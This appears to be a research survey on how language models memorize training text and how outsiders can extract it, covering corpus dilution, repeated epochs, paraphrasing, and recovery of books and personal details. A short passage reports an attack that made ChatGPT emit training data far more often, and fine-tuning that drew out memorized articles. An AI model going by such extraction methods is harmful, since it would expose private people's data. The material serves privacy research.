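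Neither result rules out serious leaks. Both studies report the attack's performance over a whole set of passages, and a few passages can be far more exposed than the rest. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a passage and how easily they could extract it, so a low membership inference score is weak evidence that a model won't output someone's address.

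### What happens to one passage in a larger corpus?

Dilution is the weakening of memorization when a passage makes up a smaller share of the training text. The most direct test of it comes from *Hubble* (2025), a set of models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues built to study memorization. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with added passages, including extracts from books, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing web documents that already contained it. The insertions totaled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

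Because the number of copies of each passage was chosen at random, any consistent difference between passages with 0 copies and passages with 16 must come from the copies. Earlier studies of models trained on natural text could not rule out that the repeated passages were also simpler or more predictable.

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, even though both had seen the same passages the same number of times. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a piece of sensitive text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Contrary to the common argument about scale, they recommend training on larger corpora to protect such text.

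This advice has two limits. The experiment held the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold, but a larger crawl of the real web may also find more copies. If a person's details appear on five times as many pages and deduplication misses the copies, those details make up the same share of the corpus as before. The added 400 billion tokens also describe people who were not in the smaller corpus. Even if dilution makes each existing record safer, the total number of people exposed could rise or fall.

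Increasing model size also works against the advantage of a larger corpus. This table gives the AUC of the simple loss-based attack on inserted biographies, for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy was almost undetectable in both models. At 16 copies, the attack was moderately successful against the smaller model and highly successful against the larger one. The larger model had 60 training tokens per parameter, a ratio at which the formula from Morris and colleagues gives an F1 of 0.50. That formula describes deduplicated text and is no longer accurate with even four copies.

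The November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues helps explain why larger models need fewer copies. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some far more common than others, and counted how many times a model saw each sequence before it could predict 90% of the bits. Capacity grew in proportion to parameters, as in earlier work, but larger models also needed to see each sequence fewer times. The researchers' explanation is that a model develops a general mechanism for storing new sequences while memorizing the common ones. When they replaced the whole dataset halfway through training, the models memorized the new sequences faster than they had the first set. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, stored some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

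If large language models behave the same way, deduplication will protect people less as models grow, because one copy may be enough for a model to memorize a text. But the evidence for this is thin. A sequence could count as memorized with ten of its 100 bits wrong, whereas one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. The models were also tiny and trained only on short random sequences. In Hubble, which used real text and much larger models, single copies had only a slight effect on the models.

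### Text seen late in training is at greater risk

Memorization also depends on when a passage appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the extra passages only during one half or one quarter of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had seen the same copies spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization of the most repeated passages rose while copies were still appearing and faded after they stopped.

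This suggests one reason dilution works. In a larger corpus, the copies of a passage are further apart, so the model has longer to forget each one before it sees the next. Two other studies fit the timing result. Hayes and colleagues found that examples seen later in training tended to be easier to detect, although example length complicated the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorize faster as training goes on, which would make late passages easier to memorize, in addition to the model having less time to forget them.

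*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows sampled passages through the training of Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and finds that much of the memorization happens early. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given a 32-token prompt from it, reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. This result is compatible with the evidence above, despite the apparent conflict, if many of the passages recur throughout the corpus, since later copies would then reinforce what the model stored early on. Forgetting should help protect a person whose details appear on one page that the model reads near the beginning of training, but not someone whose details are on hundreds of pages.

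Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. A developer can do this with a whole source known to be risky, such as a collection of court records. The advice is much less useful for personal facts scattered through ordinary web pages, because the developer would have to find them first.

### Which facts about a person can someone recover?

To see what memorization means for an individual, Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of fictional people into training data. Each biography gave a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and long random identifier. The researchers then tried to recover these facts as an attacker might. The attacker's starting knowledge ranged from just a name, in the hardest version, to the rest of the biography or all of it up to the missing fact, in the easiest. In some tests the model had to produce the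 answer, and in others the researchers checked which of 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) it assigned the highest probability.

When the prompt included the most background text, recovery from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate for biographies that appeared only 16 times in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only a name. Someone who already has most of a person's file, such as a former employer or an estranged relative, is therefore better placed to recover a fact than a stranger who has only the name. The researchers could also recover biographical passages from real European Court of Human Rights cases, which they tested only with the preceding text as the prompt.

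Success also varied by type of fact. The models could reproduce the random identifier when given the whole preceding biography, but when given only the name, they produced a generic statement instead. Every version of the attack could recover email addresses. Some of this may be guesswork, since addresses can resemble names, as with Dora Sloan's address in the paper's sample biography, dora@gmail.com. But when the researchers offered a set of similar-looking addresses, the model trained on 500 billion tokens still picked the right one 86% of the time for highly repeated biographies. Models that had never seen the biographies could often infer nationality from the name, so a correct nationality is not necessarily a leak.

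Rewording the biographies did not remove the risk. In another run, the researchers replaced exact copies with paraphrases that kept all the facts. When the attacker knew all but one fact and chose the missing one from a list, accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 89%. But when the attacker had only the name, the model was more accurate after training on paraphrases than on exact copies, at least for biographies with many versions. Wei and colleagues think varied wording teaches a model the facts themselves instead of one fixed string. Faithful rewrites of a web page in a synthetic corpus could therefore expose a person more than the same number of identical copies would, and a program that removes exact duplicates would not remove any of the rewrites.

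The models also leaked some facts that their training text did not state. The inserted chat logs came from people playing assigned characters, whose descriptions were never in the corpus. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than guessing when matching a username to a description.

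### What if the text stops growing but the models don't?

Combining these results gives a rough idea of where current models stand. Dividing a model's capacity by the number of tokens it trained on gives the average space available for each token:

capacity per training token = 3.6 × parameters ÷ training tokens

The calculation is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters and tested their membership formula on models with up to 1.5 billion. The first row of the table is a model they mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The second is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The third is a hypothetical model trained on the same text as V4-Pro, with ten times as many parameters.

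| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity per token (bits) | F1 from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 trillion parameters | 33 trillion | 21 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 16 trillion parameters | 33 trillion | 2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

V4-Pro trained on more than twice as much text as the 8-billion-parameter model, but it has about 90 times as much capacity per training token. Comparing the two models only by corpus size would miss most of the difference between them.

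The figure for V4-Pro could easily be too high. It counts all the model's parameters, but the model divides them among many specialised "experts" and activates only a few at a time, so it uses just 49 billion parameters for each token. Experts that are idle for one token can still store information about others, which is a reason to count them all. The mathematical results in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) support this, since they show that such a model can memorize a dataset while using only a small fraction of its parameters at once. Counting just the 49 billion would give 0.005 bits per token. A more serious problem is that DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters in a 4-bit format, so 3.6 bits of memorized text per parameter would fill nine tenths of the available space. At 2 bits per parameter, the figure falls to 0.10 bits per token.

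A low average is also a poor guide to how much a model memorizes of any one record, because models don't divide their capacity evenly among records. At 0.002 bits per token, a 50-token passage gets only a tenth of a bit on average. Yet the same 8-billion-parameter model could in principle hold 870 million phone numbers at 33 bits each, if it stored nothing else. It therefore has plenty of room for the details of people whom the corpus mentions often.

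No one knows how many times a text must be repeated for a model at this scale to memorize it. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus would correspond to about 5,300 in V4-Pro's. But V4-Pro has roughly 200 times as many parameters as Hubble's larger model, and larger models memorize from fewer copies. No experiment has varied model and corpus size widely enough to show which effect is stronger.

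When developers train a fixed-size model on more text, the model has less capacity for each passage. If they enlarge the model in proportion to the text, the capacity per token stays the same, at about 0.18 bits for 20 tokens per parameter. If models keep growing after the text stops growing, a tenfold increase in parameters gives ten times the capacity per token. In the hypothetical case, the simple attack then goes from useless to an F1 score of 0.85.

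That 0.85 probably reflects repeated training. If Morris and colleagues trained their larger models on the same schedule as their small ones, each model went through even the largest dataset in their test about 12 times, and a single pass would leave a weaker trace. Still, a developer with no new text to buy or collect has a strong reason to reuse old text, and may also train a larger model on it. In Epoch AI's undertraining scenario, a hundredfold increase in computing power with the text held fixed would take a model from 20 tokens per parameter to 0.2, giving it a capacity of about 18 bits per token. Storing a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so the model would have room for its entire corpus word for word. How much of that room it filled would depend on how many times it was trained on each passage.

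## What happens when scarce text is trained on repeatedly?

Once a developer has used all the suitable text it can get, any spare computing power has to go into a larger model, more passes over the same text, or both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Epoch AI already assumed that developers would reuse text when it estimated the effective stock of text.

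Much of the case for reuse comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant fitted to experiments. The first extra pass adds almost *U* tokens' worth of training. Later passes add less and less, and the total never exceeds *U* × (1 + *R*\*).

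### How many passes are worth making?

Kim and colleagues found that extra passes over the same text can make a model worse, a possibility the 2023 formula excludes. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and measured held-out loss, the prediction error on text kept out of training. The loss fell over the early passes and then rose because the models had begun to overfit, meaning they were adapting to their training text in ways that made them worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but dropped most of the overfitted runs before fitting their formula.

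Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the missing cost. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that repetition raises the loss by an amount that, in the simplest version of their law, is:

penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

*N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. An extra pass therefore hurts performance more when the model is large or the corpus is small. To test a fuller version of the law, they used it and the 2023 formula to pick models for the same computing budget and 500 million unique tokens, then trained both. The model picked with the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after 7 epochs. The one picked with the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after 3 epochs. Fewer passes should mean less memorization, but the larger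 model also has more than twice the capacity for each unique token.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the benefit directly. They found how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as a repeated run, and called that amount *U*eq. If *D* is the total number of tokens processed, repeats included, then:

value of a repeated token = (*U*eq − *U*) ÷ (*D* − *U*)

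A value of 1 means that repeated text is as good as fresh text, and 0 means that it is worthless. In the main experiments, the second pass had a value between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 epochs, where *D*/*N* is the number of training tokens per parameter. This is roughly five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

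The number of passes that gives the lowest loss also depends heavily on the training method. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) updated the model after smaller batches of text and recombined the documents into new sequences on every pass, and both changes delayed overfitting.

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion | 3.6 |
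| Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 32 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 8 |
| Chai and Xiong | 127 million | 1 billion | 15.3 |
| Min | 153 million | 1 billion | 240 |

For models of similar size trained on the same amount of text, the best number of passes differs by a factor of nine or more between Min's models and Chai and Xiong's. The "four epochs" result therefore applies to one way of training, and developers who improve their methods may go well beyond it. Training time may still limit the number of passes, since Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach its best result.

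The published scaling laws give conflicting results for the largest models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should train for fewer epochs. With their fitted constants, repetition could never help a model with the size and corpus of DeepSeek's V4-Pro more than about 15% more fresh text would. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, the same model could train for nine or ten epochs before repeated tokens became half as valuable as fresh ones. DeepSeek trained for only about one epoch, and neither calculation is a reliable guide to what developers will do, because both extrapolate from models with at most 600 million parameters to one with 1.6 trillion.

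### Repeating everything or repeating the best text

Developers can also repeat only part of a corpus. Lovelace and colleagues describe this as part of current practice, in which developers filter aggressively, give extra weight to curated text, and finish training on specialised collections. Min cites work by Fang and colleagues showing that, for the same computing power, several passes over filtered text can beat training on an unfiltered collection ten times as large. The benefit comes from the quality of the repeated text. When Chai and Xiong repeated a subset that was no better than the rest of the corpus, the result was always worse than training on fresh text.

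The choice affects anyone the text describes. Suppose a 33-trillion-token corpus contains 100 copies of a person's details, all in the tenth of the corpus that the developer considers best.

| Training plan | Times the model sees the details | Total tokens processed | Sightings per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over everything | 100 | 33 trillion | 3.0 |
| Four passes over everything | 400 | 132 trillion | 3.0 |
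| One pass over everything, plus three more over the best tenth | 400 | 42.9 trillion | 9.3 |

Training on the whole corpus four times doesn't change the share of the training text that is about a given person. Training four times on the best tenth and once on the rest about triples that share if all the text about the person is in the best tenth. Selective repetition should therefore increase the risk most for people who appear in the sources that developers favour, which may include encyclopedias, books and research papers.

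Two explanations of memorization from the previous section lead to different predictions about the second row. If a record's risk depends only on its share of the training text, as *Hubble* suggests, three extra passes over everything should make no difference. Under the explanation based on capacity, the extra passes should raise the risk. The number of parameters and the amount of unique text limit how much the model can store about each passage, and a single pass probably leaves the model well below that limit, so it can store more with each further pass.

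The evidence favours the capacity explanation. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten epochs on the same text and ran their membership inference attack after each epoch. The AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth, although each record's share of the training data stayed the same. Part of this increase reflects the training schedule, because a similar model trained on a schedule designed for one epoch scored about 0.68. The rise from 0.68 to 0.797 is still substantial.

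Another of their experiments compared two 44-million-parameter models that processed the same number of tokens. The attack scored 0.620 against a model that made one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 against one that made two passes over half of it. Both explanations predict this result, since halving the dataset doubled each remaining record's share. The second pass did not improve the attack's ability to pick out individuals at a very low false-alarm rate, so the higher average doesn't mean an attacker could confidently name more people.

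Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the models that Muennighoff and colleagues had trained. The success of membership inference rose about linearly with the number of epochs. This comparison is less well controlled, because the models trained on different subsets of a web corpus. A second family of models also did not show the same steady rise. But the result is consistent with experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored more when they saw each fact more often.

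A text's share of the training data still matters because it sets the interval between repetitions of that text. Repeating the whole corpus adds repetitions without changing the interval. Memorization seems to depend on both the number of repetitions and the interval between them.

By Chai and Xiong's measure, training on the same text a second time works almost as well as training on fresh text. But in Hayes and colleagues' experiment, using a second pass in place of fresh text raised the attack's AUC by 0.12, an increase that a developer who watches only the loss would miss. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers exaggerate the danger of models reciting their pretraining data, partly because corpora are vast and repetition is minimal. This is a fair description of V4-Pro's single pass, but the argument would be weaker for a model trained for ten epochs.

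### Repetition near the end of training

The clearest evidence on selective repetition concerns OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on a final 50 billion chosen for quality, a stage called mid-training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran this stage with about 0.1% of its tokens replaced by their own documents. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then included one from each pair at random. The institute's released model had trained on the same data without the added documents, so it was an almost perfect comparison.

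When the added documents appeared only once in training, an attack that compared the two models identified just 3.8% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For research papers that appeared several times, the increase in the probability the model gave to the text was nearly proportional to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The attack began to identify most of the papers at between four and eight copies.

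An outsider would not have the exact comparison model, but for single copies, a model trained from the same public recipe with the data in a different order kept 92% of the attack's advantage over guessing. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions removed little of the trace, leaving 89% of the average effect.

Eight copies in 4 trillion tokens is about two per trillion, but within the final 50 billion tokens it is 160 per trillion, the same share as a biography that appears 16 times in *Hubble*'s smaller corpus. A record's share of the whole run can therefore greatly understate its exposure if the developer repeats it late. The two experiments are not equivalent, though, because detecting a long paper is much easier than recovering one fact about a person.

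The spacing between repetitions also matters. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with a schedule that repeated each block of text several times in a row. Repeating blocks consecutively made the models much worse at predicting new text, by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between their loss on new text and on training text, the signal that simple membership inference attacks use. This fits the earlier finding that models forget text they stop seeing. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, because spacing out the repetitions produces a better model but makes its training text easier to detect.

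### From 16 copies to 5,280

It is hard to turn these results into a number for current models. In *Hubble*, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens exposed a biography to an attacker who already knew most of it. To have the same share of a 33-trillion-token corpus, a biography would need:

16 × 33 trillion ÷ 100 billion = 5,280 copies

Few private individuals have their details on that many pages, but the figure is probably too high. In both cases the model would see the biography once every 6.25 billion tokens on average, but in the larger run it would see it 330 times as many times in total. If that total matters as well as the interval between sightings, as the multi-epoch experiments suggest, fewer copies would be enough.

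Sixteen copies had a weaker effect in *Hubble*'s 500-billion-token corpus than in a smaller one, so the number of times a model sees a text can't be all that matters for a model of fixed size. If it were, 16 copies would be enough in a corpus of any size. For a model like *Hubble*'s, the number needed should therefore lie between 16 and 5,280, a range too wide to be of much practical use.

Even 16 is not a firm minimum for V4-Pro, because V4-Pro is much larger than *Hubble*'s models. Its training schedule and batch sizes also differ, and copies that appear late in the run would have more effect. Its corpus is 66 times the size of the largest one in the *Hubble* experiments.

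Over four epochs, a model would train 5,280 times on a biography that appears 1,320 times in the corpus, while the biography's share of the training data would remain a quarter of *Hubble*'s. A rule based on share would assign it the same risk as after one epoch, but evidence from repeated training suggests the risk would be higher.

### Does repeated training make text easier to extract?

Few studies measure both loss and privacy. The papers on limited data evaluate repetition mainly by held-out loss and benchmark scores, and Chai and Xiong say they did not measure extraction. Most of the evidence on privacy comes from membership inference, which can detect that a passage was in the training data even when the model cannot reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 passages that their attack most confidently flagged as training data after one epoch, and 713 of them were. They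 estimated that extracting even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A similar measurement after ten epochs would be much more informative about repeated training.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) offers limited direct evidence by tracking a model called DFM Decoder through three stages of further training on a corpus called Dynaword. One measure of verbatim copying from Dynaword rose from 22.8 to 24.1, then 25.4 tokens, while copying from a second corpus, Common Pile, showed no consistent trend. The result is only suggestive because the stages were not a controlled test of the number of epochs.

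von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, measured extraction against repetition more carefully, although all the copies fell within one pass. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model learned in the usual way, from left to right. The other used fill-in-the-middle training, which moves a passage from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. DeepSeek used this method for V3. Each time an excerpt came up again, it was split at different points.

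The researchers gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned the whole 32-token sequence a probability of at least 0.1%. They found 3,279 extractable passages (about 1% of those tested) for the ordinary model and 2,230 (about 0.7%) for the model trained with fill-in-the-middle. As the number of copies increased, extraction from the ordinary model rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle model started lower but rose almost in a straight line, and was higher than the ordinary model's at 128 copies.

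The method therefore seems to protect text that appears a few times but not text that a developer repeats many times. When targets were shorter, it took fewer copies for this to become the riskier method. That could matter for personal data because names and phone numbers are short, but the excerpts came from books and the shortest target was 20 tokens.

### Can regularization limit the damage?

Regularization techniques discourage overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero throughout training, so that only values that continue to be useful stay large. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, more than 30 times the usual 0.1. With this and other settings tuned, larger models kept improving on the same 200 million tokens. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their repetition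 penalty by about 70%.

These studies did not test whether memorization also falls. Stronger weight decay could make a model store less on each pass, but it could also make more passes worthwhile, which might cancel the reduction. A model can also leak training text despite a good held-out loss, as GPT-2 showed.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions. Large groups did best when each member was trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would suit a single model. This left each member more overfitted than the best single model, which is a reason to test such groups for leaks before assuming that combining models hides what each one has stored.

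Masking is a more direct way to stop a model relying on the exact wording of a passage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice, once in its original form and once with random tokens hidden:

total loss = loss on the original + λ × loss on the masked version

The constant λ sets how much the masked version counts. The method improved held-out loss about as much as 1.3 times as much unique text would. Xu and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified mathematical model in which ordinary training can succeed by memorizing details peculiar to one passage. Hiding some of those details makes them less reliable, so the model depends more on patterns that also hold elsewhere. This is a reason to expect less memorization, but they report results for loss and benchmarks, not for memorization itself. The model also still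 trains on the full original text, and that training still rewards it for predicting a phone number it has seen before.

Goldfish loss, summarized in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), removes some of the incentive to memorize. It leaves selected tokens out of the training loss, so the model sees them but isn't trained to predict them. If a developer repeats the corpus, the method should leave out the same tokens on every pass. Otherwise, the model could eventually learn every token.

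### Does paraphrasing remove personal facts?

Developers can also paraphrase scarce text, so that a model trains on five rewritten versions of a page instead of five identical copies. Qin and colleagues compared this with plain repetition, using a small language model to rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, FAQs, tables or mathematics problems. Paraphrasing gave better results for small models with little text, but the law they fitted predicts that it will be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. That prediction is extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters, and NVIDIA already trains much larger models on rewritten web pages.

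Paraphrasing should reduce verbatim copying, because no single wording recurs often enough for the model to learn it, but it doesn't necessarily protect the facts. Models trained on *Hubble*'s paraphrased biographies still revealed the facts in them, sometimes more readily than models trained on exact copies did. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* warns that rewritten text is not inherently private, and cites evidence that a model's tendency to recite text is a poor guide to what it will reveal when questioned. A developer who tests only for exact copies could therefore conclude that paraphrasing had protected the facts when it had made them easier to extract.

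The style of the rewriting probably matters. An FAQ about a named person puts the name next to each fact and pairs the fact with a question much like one a curious stranger would ask. No study has compared styles in this way.

Training on a paraphrase does not always help a model with the original text. In another *Hubble* experiment, models trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the original versions. A paraphrased biography may be easier to learn from because it attaches simple facts to a name. A careless paraphrase might accidentally protect the person by dropping a phone number or getting a digit wrong, but developers want accurate paraphrases.

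## How much training text can outsiders recover from released models?

Outsiders can recover only part of what a model has memorized. How much depends on what the developer has released and what the outsider already knows. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any passage, control how it samples tokens, and train it further. Some interfaces keep the parameters private but report the probability of each token in text that a user submits. A chat interface returns only text, which the developer can filter first.

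| Access | What an outsider can do | What the outsider needs to know already | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published parameters | Measure, search and retrain the model | To recover a chosen passage, usually its opening | Nothing about copies that people have downloaded |
| Output probabilities | Score a suspected passage | The passage itself | Stop reporting probabilities |
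| Chat interface | Read what the model writes | To recover a chosen passage, usually its opening | Add filters, or change or withdraw the model |

Someone trying to extract any training text needs to know much less than someone looking for a particular passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered gigabytes of training text from models such as Pythia and LLaMA without knowing in advance what it contained. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that memorized text made up 0.1% to 1% of the open models' output in that study. ChatGPT's training as a chatbot made it much less likely to recite memorized text but didn't remove that text from the model. Nasr and colleagues found an attack that made ChatGPT drop its usual style and output training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

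Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which gives outsiders a little of the control that published parameters offer. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and it then output pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorized in earlier training.

### Why an exact match on one output undercounts

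The usual extraction test always takes the model's most probable next token and, in most studies, requires an exact match over 50 tokens. Most products instead choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the passage:

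*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Even if the model gives every token a 90% chance, a 50-token passage has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A passage therefore gets a high probability only if the model gives nearly every token a very high one.

An exact match is still a strict requirement, since a single misplaced space makes the test fail. In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the continuations they could find within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*). Nobody can check every variant, because changing just two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion. They searched for the most probable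 ones, so the true total is at least as high as the one they found.

One example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The usual test examines only one output, which has a probability of 14.8% and differs slightly from the book, so the test reports a failure. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and the exact text and the close variants the search found have a combined probability of 71.6%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

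| What counts as success | Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The usual single output matches exactly | 0 | Never succeeds |
| A randomly sampled output matches exactly | 14.3% | 20 |
| A randomly sampled output is within five edits | At least 71.6% | 3 or fewer |

The choice of measure also makes a large difference when many passages are tested. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, the usual test counted 0.61% as extractable. Counting every passage with at least a 0.1% chance of near-verbatim reproduction raised the share to 2.57%. The rate for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the looser measure was not just counting predictable prose.

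Allowing five edits makes sense for a page of a novel but not for a phone number, because five edits could change most of its digits. For identifiers, the best measure is the probability of an exact match over repeated attempts.

### When does a match show memorization?

Short matches, by contrast, can overstate how much training text is extractable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with similar passages from after its training. When the model had to complete only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

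Names and email addresses are short, so a model might produce them without having memorized them. Researchers who report leaks of personal data therefore need to test comparable details that were not in the training data.

Morris and colleagues argue that extraction is weak evidence of memorization because models can also complete so much unseen text. Cooper and colleagues reply that this goes too far, partly because near-copies of the supposedly unseen text may have been in the training data. They count a passage as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable unseen text.

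They applied this rule to *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, using a newer novel by the same author for comparison. The model had memorized 68.5% of the book by this rule. But a passage can count as memorized even if the model has only about a 10⁻²¹ chance of generating it, and at a thousand attempts a second, generating such a passage would take longer than the age of the universe. Someone could expect to recover 12.3% of the book exactly within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% allowing five edits.

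Even these smaller figures apply only if the person can recognise the right answer. A researcher compares each output with the book, but a stranger looking for someone's address may get thousands of different addresses and have no way to tell which is real. If the true address has a 14% chance of appearing in each attempt and every wrong one is much rarer, it will stand out after a few dozen attempts, but with a 0.1% chance it probably won't.

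Published parameters make training text easier to recover because anyone who has them can search directly for the model's most probable continuations, while a user of a chat interface can only keep prompting. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that such a search often finds a near-verbatim copy of a passage in one try, even when random sampling would need about a thousand.

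### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how memorization varies between individual works. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They chose half the books at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

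For each book, they took overlapping 100-token passages starting about ten characters apart, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold, which is 1% in this table. All three models were trained on Books3.

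| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Like *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage in both Llama models, even at a threshold of 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how exposed a particular work or person is.

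Models of similar size also differed widely. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not said whether they trained on Books3, so different training data may explain part of the gap. But Meta trained all its Llama models on Books3, and the newer ones still tended to memorize more of a given book than older ones of about the same size. The study does not establish which training choices caused these differences.

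Someone who already had more of the text could recover more of the rest. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. For the first *Harry Potter* book, however, the researchers needed little more than the opening few words to get a nearly complete copy, because they controlled how the model generated text. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

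### Books in production models

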